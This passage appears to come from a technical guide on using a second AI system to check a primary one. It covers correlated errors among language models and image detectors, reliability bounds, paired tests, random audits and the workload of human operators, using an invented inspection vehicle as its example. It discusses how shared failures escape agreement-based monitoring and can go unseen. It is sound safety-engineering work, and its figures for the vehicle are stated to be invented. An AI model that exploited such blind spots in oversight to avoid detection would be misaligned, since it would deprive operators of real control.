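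Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with noise. The correlations probably overstate how similar the models are, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the questions and independently give probabilities between 45% and 55%. Both errors are close to −0.5 whenever the answer is "yes" and close to +0.5 whenever it is "no", so they correlate almost perfectly even though the forecasters share no false belief. The résumé correlations have a similar weakness, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same person's rating.

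Two systems that are both missing the same information can be wrong together, so the result is a warning even if the cause isn't a shared bias. In that case, the remedy would be to give one system more information, and a third provider might not help. The models are also old by 2026 standards.

Newer models show a similar pattern on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The team gives no rate expected by chance for comparison. Depending on how they counted, questions that only one or two models missed could have raised the figure, since a lone model always matches itself.

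A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to correlated errors and conclude that reliability won't come from consensus. Unequal ability must also be part of the explanation. The models averaged about 75%, so the vote did much better than a typical member but worse than the best model, which had only one of the 15 votes.

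Their results are more encouraging for a check that calls a person when two systems disagree. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, all but five. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29 wrong, so on 24 of those another model had the right answer and would have disagreed with it. No single model necessarily caught all 24, so a buyer would have to find out which one caught the most.

Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models didn't have, or on a court ruling issued after their training. Switching models would help little with these questions, but giving the second system the document might help.

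The models' answers also grouped more by ability than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison includes right answers, and two accurate models often agree because both are usually right.

### Measuring difference by compression

A buyer often can't find out how a commercial model was built. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for signs of independence in the text that models produce. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between each pair of models in two ways. Semantic distance measures how much the responses differ in meaning, as judged by a separate neural network. Compression distance measures how much they differ in their text patterns.

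Compression software shortens a text by using patterns that recur in it. If two responses have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. With *C*(*x*) as the compressed size of response *x*, and *C*(*xy*) as the compressed size of *x* and *y* joined together, the distance is

[*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).

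Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 750 bytes together, the distance is (750 − 400)/500 = 0.70. If they compress to 550 bytes together, it is 0.30.

This raw distance also depends on which characters the models use. A model that uses many emoji will seem far from one that doesn't, even if they build their sentences similarly. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each response, which keeps the same bytes but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. They used the shuffled distances to predict the raw ones, then subtracted each prediction from the raw distance to get an adjusted value. A positive value means that two models arrange their text more differently than their characters alone would suggest. Two pairs of models had nearly the same raw distance, 0.675 and 0.678, but adjusted values of −0.047 and +0.013.

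They then compared the models on ten sets of questions with definite answers. For each of the 703 pairs, they calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. They corrected this for chance using how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer, which is a more demanding baseline than assuming random picking.

Pairs with a greater adjusted distance shared fewer failures. With accuracy and semantic distance held fixed, the average correlation between adjusted distance and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Semantic distance did not predict shared failures. With accuracy held fixed, its correlation with them was −0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero.

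The association is modest. Squaring −0.216 gives 0.047, so after the controls the adjusted distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank for shared failure. Average shared failure still fell by almost half, from 0.167 in the closest group of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant, but an average over many pairs is weak evidence about any one of them.

The adjustment is essential because, without it, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure rather than less. A buyer who simply compressed two models' outputs might therefore choose the wrong pair. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing distant models makes a combined system more reliable. For now, the measure could help a buyer shortlist language models, but it is too weak to decide between two finalists.

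### A second check simple enough to be perfect

The separate failure rates of two imperfect systems aren't enough to work out how often both will fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that a very simple second system permits a different argument. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor, just as a "hold" from either AI system can stop the inspection vehicle.

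A system is perfect in this sense if its design never causes a dangerous failure, however long it runs. Let *p*(A) be the probability that system A fails on a given demand, and *p*(B) the probability that system B is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*(A) × *p*(B).

The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the two can't fail together.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
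3. On that assumption, both fail exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B was either perfect or imperfect from the day its builders finished it, whatever demand comes next. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are known, the two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

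or one joint failure in 100,000 demands. This bound holds even if an imperfect B fails on exactly the same cases as A.

The result is an average over two situations. There is a 99% chance that the two systems never fail together, and a 1% chance that B adds no protection and both fail together once in 1,000 demands. B is the same program each time, so a plant with an imperfect B faces the higher risk on every demand.

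The 1% is also a judgement that nobody can measure directly. According to Littlewood and Rushby, an exact specification, a mathematical proof that the program meets that specification, and tests without failures could support it. Assessors will be unsure of both probabilities, and evidence that the task is harder than they thought should make them raise both.

No number of successful tests can distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) therefore allow B a tiny probability of failure, which adds at most that amount to the bound. They consider a reactor whose protection system faces about 100 demands in 50 years. If B fails at most once in 10,000 demands, it has a 99% chance of handling all of them without failing. But an allowance that large would raise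 the bound in the example from 0.00001 to about 0.00011, while an allowance of one in a million would raise it only to 0.000011.

A large neural network usually can't be described as possibly perfect. The inspection vehicle's original second system misses 20 hazards in 100, so it is certainly imperfect and *p*(B) is 1. The bound is then just the primary's failure rate.

A network that had passed every test would be in only a slightly better position. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that strong assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and a trained network's workings are opaque. There is usually no exact specification to check it against, either. A programmer can specify "hold if the range is under 2 m", but nobody can specify every arrangement of pixels that shows a cable. Testing alone can't make up for this. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and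 nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about even.

A simple program also has to be perfect at the whole job. If a program holds the vehicle whenever the sonar range is under 2 m, a proof can show that it compares the numbers correctly, but not that a thin cable returns an echo. A 1% chance of imperfection might be a fair estimate for a rule that keeps the vehicle above a certain depth, but it would be far too optimistic for a claim that the path is clear.

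Simple checks can also be crude. A car's radar can trigger emergency braking without any AI, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that collisions ahead are only one kind of hazard and that braking isn't always a good response. If the primary system recognises an empty cardboard box and drives on, the radar check may detect only an obstruction and brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a separate AI safety system that responds earlier and more gently, perhaps by changing lanes, so that the simple check rarely has to act. On the inspection vehicle, a second AI system could likewise call the operator, and a fixed range limit could stop the vehicle if both AI systems are wrong.

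### Choosing for the inspection vehicle

Suppose a buyer has two candidates for the vehicle's second system. The primary is the same as before: it misses 20 of 100 hazards and makes 198 false holds in 10,000 decisions. The candidates' figures are invented too.

The camera model is a newer version of the primary. It misses only 12 hazards, but 11 of them are among the 20 that the primary also misses. It wrongly outputs "hold" in 99 clear cases, and the primary makes the same error in 60 of them.

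The sonar model is weaker than the primary. It misses 25 hazards and wrongly outputs "hold" in 495 clear cases. But its errors are independent of the primary's, both among the hazards and among the clear cases, so it misses only 5 of the 20 hazards the primary misses and shares 10 of the primary's false holds.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the buyer makes the camera model the new primary and pairs it with the sonar model, again with independent errors.

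| | Old primary with camera model | Old primary with sonar model | Camera model with sonar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" with a hazard | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| "Proceed" with a clear way | 9,663 | 9,217 | 9,311 |
| Chance of a hazard after "proceed" | 0.11% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Disagreements over a hazard | 10 | 35 | 31 |
| Disagreements over a clear way | 177 | 673 | 584 |
| Calls to the operator | 187 | 708 | 615 |

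The camera model is more than twice as good as the sonar model at finding hazards, but it is the worse of the two to pair with the old primary. Used alone, the camera model would miss 12 hazards and make no calls to a person. Pairing it with the old primary stops only one more hazard and adds 187 calls.

With the old primary, the sonar model stops six more hazards than the camera model but adds 521 calls, or about 87 for each extra hazard. If the vehicle waits 25 s for each call, it waits 36 minutes per extra hazard. This is worthwhile if a snagged cable can lead to the loss of the vehicle and the operator has time for the calls.

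The operator's mistakes could reverse the choice. With the sonar model, 35 calls are about a real hazard, and in 20 of them the old primary alone would have held. If the operator wrongly sends the vehicle in on a share *q* of such calls, it meets 5 + 35*q* hazards with the sonar model and 11 + 10*q* with the camera model. These are equal when *q* is 0.24, so an operator who misjudges more than about a quarter of the real hazards would be safer with the camera model.

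If the buyer can afford both the camera and sonar models, the camera model is best used to replace the old primary. Together, the two models miss only 3 hazards and produce fewer calls than the old primary and the sonar model do. The buyer then gets the more accurate model without relying on it to catch errors it shares with the old primary.

All of this depends on the sonar model's errors being independent, and thin cables may be hard for sonar as well as for cameras. If the sonar model missed 11 of the 20 hazards that the old primary missed, it would let as many through as the camera model and produce nearly four times as many calls. Before paying for the sonar, the buyer needs to know how many of the primary's missed hazards the sonar model would also miss.

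## Testing for shared errors and auditing agreed cases

To find out how many of the primary system's missed hazards a second system also misses, a tester has to run both systems on the same cases and know the right answer to each.

### A paired test

A paired test has five steps:

1. Collect cases like those the machine will meet in service.
2. Have someone work out the right answer to each case without seeing either system's output.
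3. Run both systems on every case, as separately as they will run in service.
4. Count how often both were right, only one was right, and both were wrong.
5. Compare the number of joint errors with the number that independent errors would produce, and report the uncertainty.

The tester should count hazards and clear cases separately, since pooling them exaggerates the link between errors. The tester should also keep the cases where a system gave no usable answer. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives the same advice for medical tests, warning that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the estimates.

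Suppose the inspection vehicle's original pair, the one with 15 shared misses, faces 100 labelled hazards.

| | Second system right | Second system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Primary wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, give a way to judge such a table. If system A fails *F*(A) of *T* tests and system B fails *F*(B), independent failures would coincide on

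*E* = *F*(A) × *F*(B) / *T*

tests on average, which is 20 × 20/100 = 4 here. To see whether chance could explain the difference between 4 and 15, they divide it by its standard deviation:

*Z* = (observed − *E*) / √(*F*(A) *F*(B) (*T* − *F*(A)) (*T* − *F*(B)) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))).

A *Z* near 0 is consistent with independence, and a *Z* above 2 would rarely occur by chance. The vehicle's pair has *Z* = 11/1.61 = 6.8, so its errors are clearly not independent.

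The size of the overlap is less certain. The second system missed 15 of the 20 hazards the primary missed, or 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 53% to 89%. If the other figures are right, the chance of a hazard after an agreed "proceed" is therefore between 0.11% and 0.19%. The buyer choosing between a sonar model and a camera model has a similar problem. The sonar model missed 5 of the 20 hazards the old primary missed (interval 11% to 47%), and the camera model missed 11 (34% to 74%). These intervals overlap, so the buyer would do well to test on more hazards before paying for the sonar.

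An excess of joint errors does not show why the systems fail together. *Z* assumes that all the tests are equally hard, but some hazards may be hard for any system. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a way to separate shared difficulty from other causes of joint errors in panels of language models. It groups labelled cases by difficulty, measures each model's errors within each group, and simulates how often a majority of models with those error rates would be right if they voted independently. If the real panel does worse than the simulation, shared difficulty can't be the whole explanation. For the vehicle, a tester could check for excess joint errors in murky and clear water separately. If the excess disappears within each group, the remedy is a second system that works better in murky water. If it remains, the tester should look for a shared fault.

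### Two published tests

Nogueira and colleagues applied their method to programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 contest-style problems. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and ran the others on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The average *Z* for a pair of programs was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases.

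Part of that rise may come from the number of tests. *Z* reaches its maximum, √(*T* − 1), when two programs fail exactly the same tests. This maximum is 3 for 10 tests and 4.4 for 20. Each problem had about 10 ordinary tests and 21 edge cases, so *Z* could go higher on the edge cases. Dividing *Z* by √(*T* − 1) before comparing test sets of different sizes corrects for this by turning it into an ordinary correlation, which is 0.69 for the vehicle's pair.

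A simulated majority vote of three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.90. This was 43% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%. Changing the prompt made little difference. The pair of models with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain, but no combination did better than GPT-OSS alone. The twelve models did not include the largest systems available. A check that calls in a person could also gain more than a vote.

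Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. A shared weakness can therefore make two systems fail on different test cases, and later fail together on a case the test didn't include. A tester should examine the cases where only one system was wrong as well as the joint errors.

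Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, deal with images that contain several objects. If one missed bicycle makes a whole image count as wrong, the result says little about the other objects in it. They therefore count errors object by object, including objects that a system reports but that aren't there, and average two measures over all images:

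- coverage, the share of objects that at least one system gets right;
- certainty, the share that every system gets right.

With two systems, 1 minus coverage is the share of cases in which both are wrong, and coverage minus certainty is the share in which only one is right. Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs of seven detection models on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. In a separate comparison, they gave one model, YOLOv8n, a second view from a camera 30 cm to the left.

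| Pair | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 67.8% | 25.1% | 7.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 76.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| YOLOv8n with two cameras | 76.7% | 7.8% | 15.5% |

FCOS and SSD made the fewest joint errors of any pair, although SSD scored lowest of the five models that Nagao and Machida also tested alone. The two related YOLO models made twice as many joint errors as FCOS and SSD. Adding a different model helped YOLOv8n more than adding a camera, but Nagao and Machida varied only the cameras' positions, so their comparison doesn't measure how much a second camera helps when the first one freezes. All the results come from one simulated town.

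Coverage directly measures joint errors, which operators most need to know about. It doesn't test independence, because a pair of systems can have few joint errors simply by being accurate. To test independence, the tester also needs each system's own error rate on the same objects.

### When a test finds no joint errors

A good pair may make no joint errors in a test even if its true joint error rate is above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. The rule works for more than about 30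 trials.

Showing that joint errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials with no joint errors. The trials also have to be representative and independent of each other. If the vehicle takes 30,000 pictures while hovering near one cable, those pictures are much closer to one trial than to 30,000.

A pair that barely meets the target will probably fail this test. Even a pair with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a joint error. One joint error raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials in all.

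### Why the record of calls is not enough

Each time the systems disagree, the operator decides which was right, and these decisions automatically build up a record of each system's errors. But a shared error never produces a disagreement, so it never enters the record, however long the record gets. None of the 15 shared misses is among the 398 calls made by the vehicle's pair.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake, which is called discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, recheck only the patients whose two results differ, and treat matching results as correct. The FDA gives an invented example with 220 patients whose true condition is known.

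| | New test right | New test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older test right | 204 | 1 |
| Older test wrong | 8 | 7 |

The two tests disagree on nine patients. Rechecking those nine exposes only one of the new test's eight errors, because the older test made the other seven too. If the researchers then correct the older results where the recheck contradicts them, the tests appear to agree on 219 of 220 patients (99.5%), but the new test was right on 212 (96.4%). FDA points out that even replacing the recheck with a coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for testing without a perfect standard, says researchers typically advise against this practice because its estimates are biased. According to FDA, an unbiased estimate requires someone to also find the true answer for at least a sample of the agreed cases.

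### Random audits and staged hazards

In a random audit, someone checks randomly chosen agreed cases against better evidence than the systems had. For the inspection vehicle, this could be a slow sonar survey of the path right after the approach. The original coarse image isn't enough, since it may be the reason both systems were wrong. A cable across the path won't snag the vehicle every time, so some shared misses will go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

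Shared errors are rare among agreed cases, so random audits have to be numerous. If a share *p* of the cases contains a shared error, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

checks. In a staged test, the tester places hazards in the vehicle's path on purpose, and *p* is then the share of hazards that both systems miss.

| | Pair with independent errors | Pair with 15 shared misses |
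|---|---|---|
| Hazards among agreed "proceed" cases | 4 in 9,512 | 15 in 9,523 |
| Random audits needed | about 7,100 | about 1,900 |
| Share of hazards both systems miss | 4% | 15% |
| Staged hazards needed | 74 | 19 |

(Drawing without repeats from one fixed log of 9,523 cases would take about 1,720 audits instead of 1,900.)

An auditor can check fewer cases by concentrating on the conditions that seem most dangerous. Suppose 12 of the 15 shared misses are among 1,000 agreed "proceed" cases in murky water. Auditing about 220 of those cases at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one shared miss. The auditor still needs to check some cases from clear water, in case the guess about murky water is wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor has to give more weight to errors from groups that were sampled less heavily, so an error found where one case in five was checked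 counts as five errors.

Staged hazards also reduce the number of trials needed to apply the rule of three. If 300 staged hazards produce no joint miss, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of hazards that both systems miss. Where hazards block 1% of approaches, that limit is equivalent to 1 joint miss in 10,000 approaches. Establishing the same limit from ordinary approaches would take 30,000 of them with no joint miss.

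This shortcut works only if the staged hazards are as hard to detect as the real ones, and they may well be easier. If a diver strings a new orange rope across a well-lit path, the test doesn't cover thin cables or dark backgrounds. The FDA calls the same problem in medicine spectrum bias, which arises, for example, when a study includes only very healthy and very ill people and leaves out the harder cases in between. Staged tests also can't include hazards that nobody has thought of. Random audits can find these because they sample whatever the vehicle actually meets.

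If a staged test only plays stored pictures to the two models, it also bypasses the camera, the sonar routine, the work order and the shared log. The test is more informative if it runs on the installed vehicle and includes staged faults, such as a frozen image, a blocked sonar or a work order for the wrong weld. The tester can then see whether anyone gets a call.

The staged result isn't an agreed error rate, and converting it into one requires knowing how common hazards are at the site.

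### High agreement between models

Many published studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*(o) − *p*(e)) / (1 − *p*(e)).

Here *p*(o) is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*(e) is the share expected if each gave its answers at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

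The vehicle's systems each output "proceed" 97.2% of the time, so they would agree on 94.6% of cases by chance. The pair with independent errors agrees on 95.8% and has a kappa of 0.22. The pair with 15 shared misses agrees on 96.0% and has a kappa of 0.26. The pair with shared misses is more dangerous but scores higher, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but still counts a shared error as agreement.

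In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading agreement between models can be. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 the same 100 extracts from online maths lessons. Each model had to choose one of five reasons for a pupil's wrong answer, or "not applicable" if the extract didn't contain enough evidence. Two people labelled the extracts separately and then settled their differences without seeing the models' answers.

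| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| One model with the human consensus | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the models with the human consensus | 0.568 |
| The two people, before they discussed their answers | 0.588 |

The models tended to depart from the human labels in the same way, so the first row alone could wrongly suggest that their labels were reliable. When they disagreed with the human label, they most often chose "conceptual gap", meaning that the pupil had misunderstood the underlying mathematics. They also withheld a diagnosis less often. Each model chose "not applicable" for only 9 or 10 extracts, compared with 21 in the human consensus. In one of those 21, the recording became unclear before the pupil reached a final answer, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A stronger setup, Gemini 3.6 Flash with the maximum reasoning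 effort, matched the human consensus no better (0.594).

Some of the gap between the models and the human consensus may be human error, because the two people initially agreed with each other about as well as the models agreed with the consensus. Cohn and colleagues also chose extracts that were hard to classify, so the figures may not apply to ordinary lessons. The habit of diagnosing without enough evidence is still a warning for remote operation, where two systems may both output "proceed" on an image too murky to judge. A paired test should include such images, with "hold" as the right answer.

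### Estimating errors without labels

Labels are expensive, so statisticians have long tried to do without them. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several raters who classify the same cases. It starts with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority's, and uses those answers to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

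The method usually assumes conditional independence. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of tests for cattle disease, explains that two tests are conditionally independent if, once the animal's true condition is known, the result of one gives no further information about the result of the other. For the vehicle, this means that the two systems' errors are independent both among the hazards and among the clear cases, which is what a test for shared errors is supposed to check.

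Even with this assumption, two systems at one site don't provide enough information. Their answers can combine in four ways, and since the four shares add up to 1, they supply three separate numbers. There are five unknowns: two miss rates, two false-alarm rates and the frequency of hazards. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second site can make up the difference. Two sites supply six numbers, and there are six unknowns if each system has the same error rates at both sites and only the frequency of hazards differs. More generally, *R* systems need at least

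*S* = *R* / (2^(*R* − 1) − 1)

sites, as *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains. Three systems can therefore manage with one site.

The assumption of independence can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the vehicle's pair, which misses 15% of hazards jointly, works at one site where hazards block 1% of approaches and another where they block 10%. With unlimited data, the Hui and Walter method would give these estimates:

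| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that each system misses | 20% | 5.9% |
| Hazards that both systems miss | 15% | 0.35% |
| Approaches with a hazard, first site | 1% | 0.85% |
| Approaches with a hazard, second site | 10% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a hazard after an agreed "proceed", first site | 0.16% | 0.003% |

The last estimate is about fifty times too low. When both systems miss a hazard, they give the same answers as they do in clear water, so the method counts most of the shared misses as clear cases. The estimates also reproduce the observed answers at both sites exactly, so checking their fit to the data could not reveal the mistake. The FDA warns of the same problem in medical testing, where models that fit equally well can give very different error rates, and recommends reporting the range of results.

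*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models because they share training data and much else. Without that assumption, the method of Dawid and Skene can't be used, and the answers can narrow the error rates only to a range. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead includes the dependence between models in the calculation. With only two systems and yes-or-no answers, this adds unknowns without adding data.

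When two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 4.2% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 4.2%, and we can know this without labelled answers. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit, because two systems that always agree could both be wrong every time.

A random sample of checked answers avoids most of these difficulties. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points to two families of estimators that combine many model labels with a few correct ones. Their validity depends on how the researcher drew the sample, not on assumptions about how the models err. A random audit of agreed cases has the same advantage.

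### When to test again

A test result describes one pair of systems, with particular sensors, at a particular kind of site. If any of these changes, the result may no longer apply.

A model update is the most frequent reason to retest. Nogueira and colleagues note that any fixed selection of models risks going out of date within months. After an update, the 30,000 trials behind a rule-of-three limit describe a system that is no longer in use. The operator should ask suppliers to announce every update, and should keep the labelled cases to retest both systems before the new version goes into service. The operator should also withhold some of those cases from the people who train the systems, since a model that has learned the test cases will do better on them than on new ones.

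At a new site, the vehicle may meet different hazards, or the same ones more often. If hazards block 10% of approaches instead of 1%, the pair with independent errors makes about 670 calls in 10,000 decisions, up from 420, although neither system has changed. A change in the agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether the systems are performing better or worse. Measuring their performance at the new site requires new staged hazards and new audits.

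Changing or moving a sensor, or altering the software that processes its data, also calls for a retest. A new camera may give the primary system a clearer picture but also add a shared fault, for example if the second system starts taking its distance readings from the same camera.

An unexplained rise in agreement can be a sign of a new shared fault, though it is easy to mistake for an improvement. In the earlier example, the number of calls fell from 420 to 210 when the second system began copying half of the primary's answers. In 10,000 decisions, chance alone typically moves the number of calls by about 20 either way, so a drop of 210 is far too large to be chance. The engineers should check what the second system can read and whether someone has retrained it on the primary's answers. But some new shared faults change the number of calls too little to notice. The earlier drop from 420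 calls to 398, for instance, is well within the range of chance. To catch a change of that size, the operator has to repeat the staged hazards on a schedule, even when nothing seems to have changed.

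## Showing the result to the operator and acting on it

Before the machine starts work, the designer has to decide what it will do after each result of the check. The paired test limits what the machine may do when the two systems agree, and calling the operator helps only as far as the operator is accurate.

### A response for each result

| Result | What the inspection vehicle does | What the operator does |
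|---|---|---|
| Both "proceed" | Approaches, if the tested chance of a hazard is low enough | Nothing, apart from audits |
| Both "hold" | Keeps away and tries again later | Reviews welds that stay blocked |
| Different answers | Goes into a safe hold | Settles the question or skips the weld |
| An answer is missing, late or invalid | Goes into a safe hold | Finds out why before doing anything else |
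| No reply from the operator | Stays in the hold until a set time, then returns to base | Reviews the case afterwards |

The acceptable chance of a hazard depends on the stakes. Suppose skipping a weld costs £500 for a return visit and meeting a hazard costs £400,000 on average. An approach is then worth the risk only if the chance of a hazard is below about 500/400,000, or 0.125%. With independent errors, the chance is 0.04%, which meets this limit, but with 15 shared misses it is 0.16%, which doesn't. The test results are consistent with anything from 0.11% to 0.19% for the second figure, and a cautious designer would use the upper end. A pair that fails the limit can still be good enough for a less risky action, such as photographing the weld from further away.

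An agreed "hold" also needs a limit, because it is wrong about 6% of the time. That error rate is acceptable for trying again tomorrow, but not for recording the weld as permanently out of reach.

The comparator must never treat a missing answer as agreement. If it accepted the primary's answer whenever the second system missed its deadline, those decisions would go unchecked, and they may be the difficult ones, since a cluttered scene can take longer to process. A late answer may also be out of date, because the water can change in the meantime. It is safest for the comparator to send a new "agreed" signal before each approach and for the vehicle to move only when it receives one. The vehicle then also holds if the comparator crashes. However, if the second system is late in 1% of 10,000 decisions, the vehicle makes about 100 extra holds, and someone will be tempted to switch the second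 system off.

A machine that can't safely hold its position needs an action chosen in advance. A drone might climb to a set height and fly home, and a truck might slow down and leave the road. The action has to work without the link and without either AI system's answer, because both are in doubt. It also needs its own test, because it can create a new hazard, for example if a truck pulls over on a narrow bridge.

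### What the operator's errors do to the gain

Most of the vehicle's figures so far are based on the operator settling every call correctly. Suppose instead that the operator is right four times in five, both when there is a hazard and when the way is clear.

With the pair that shares 15 misses, 10 of the 398 disagreements involve a hazard. The operator lets the vehicle into 2 of those hazards, and it also enters the 15 that both systems miss, since the operator isn't alerted to them. The vehicle therefore enters 17 hazards in total, compared with 20 for the primary system alone. With independent errors, disagreements involve 32 hazards, the operator lets the vehicle into about 6 of them, and the total is about 10.

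The table also includes a third rule, under which the vehicle skips the weld after any disagreement and calls nobody.

| Rule after a disagreement | Hazards entered, 15 shared misses | Hazards entered, independent errors | Clear approaches lost | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the primary | 20 | 20 | 198 | none |
| Call the operator | 17 | 10 | 82 | 398 or 420 |
| Skip the weld | 15 | 4 | 392 | none |

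Skipping is safer than calling, because a fallible operator sometimes sends the vehicle into a hazard that one of the systems had found. The operator mainly helps by recovering 310 clear approaches that the vehicle would otherwise have skipped. With the pair that shares 15 misses, calling also sends the vehicle into 2 extra hazards, so it beats skipping only if a hazard costs less than about 155 times as much as a skipped weld. With independent errors, the limit is about 48 times. At £400,000 for a hazard and £500 for a skipped weld, the ratio is 800, so the vehicle should skip the weld unless the operator can do better than four out of five.

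This operator would call 312 of the disagreements "clear" and send the vehicle in. Of those, 2 conceal a hazard, or 0.64%, which is four times the risk when the same two systems agree on "proceed".

When every weld has to be inspected, skipping isn't an option, so the fair comparison is with the primary alone. On that comparison, the pair with shared misses makes 133 calls for each hazard it avoids, and at 25 s a call the vehicle waits 55 minutes. The pair with independent errors makes 44 calls, and the vehicle waits 18 minutes. Both waits are minor compared with losing a vehicle, so waiting time alone is seldom a reason to give up the calls.

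Attention is a more serious limit, because the operator's accuracy won't stay at 80% under every workload. If it falls to 50% on the hazards, the gain disappears and the vehicle enters 20 hazards with either pair. In half of the disagreements over a hazard, the primary had correctly held, and an operator who guesses will wrongly overrule it as often as they correctly heed the second system's warnings in the other half.

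The load also depends on how many machines call the same person. Suppose an operator watches twelve vehicles, each making 30 decisions an hour. If 4% of decisions lead to a call, the operator gets about 14 calls an hour, or five minutes of work. If the systems disagree as often as the two image classifiers did (23%), the operator gets about 84 calls an hour, or 28 minutes of work, and many calls will arrive while the operator is busy with another.

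*Introducing ROADS* (2025) gives some evidence from remote operation, though not from a check with two AI systems. It compared three ways for a remote operator to guide automated vehicles through road works, with one to four requests at a time. Operators attended to requests less promptly as the number of vehicles rose, and with four vehicles they differed widely in how well they coped. Path planning seemed to let one person guide more vehicles for the same workload, so a better interface can recover some of the lost capacity.

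*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that passing a case to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to handle it. An operator with 20 seconds and one coarse image may lack both context and time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it.

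### How people use two AI opinions

Experiments on this question have mostly used everyday judgements, such as pricing a car, rather than supervising a remote machine. They can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size in a control room.

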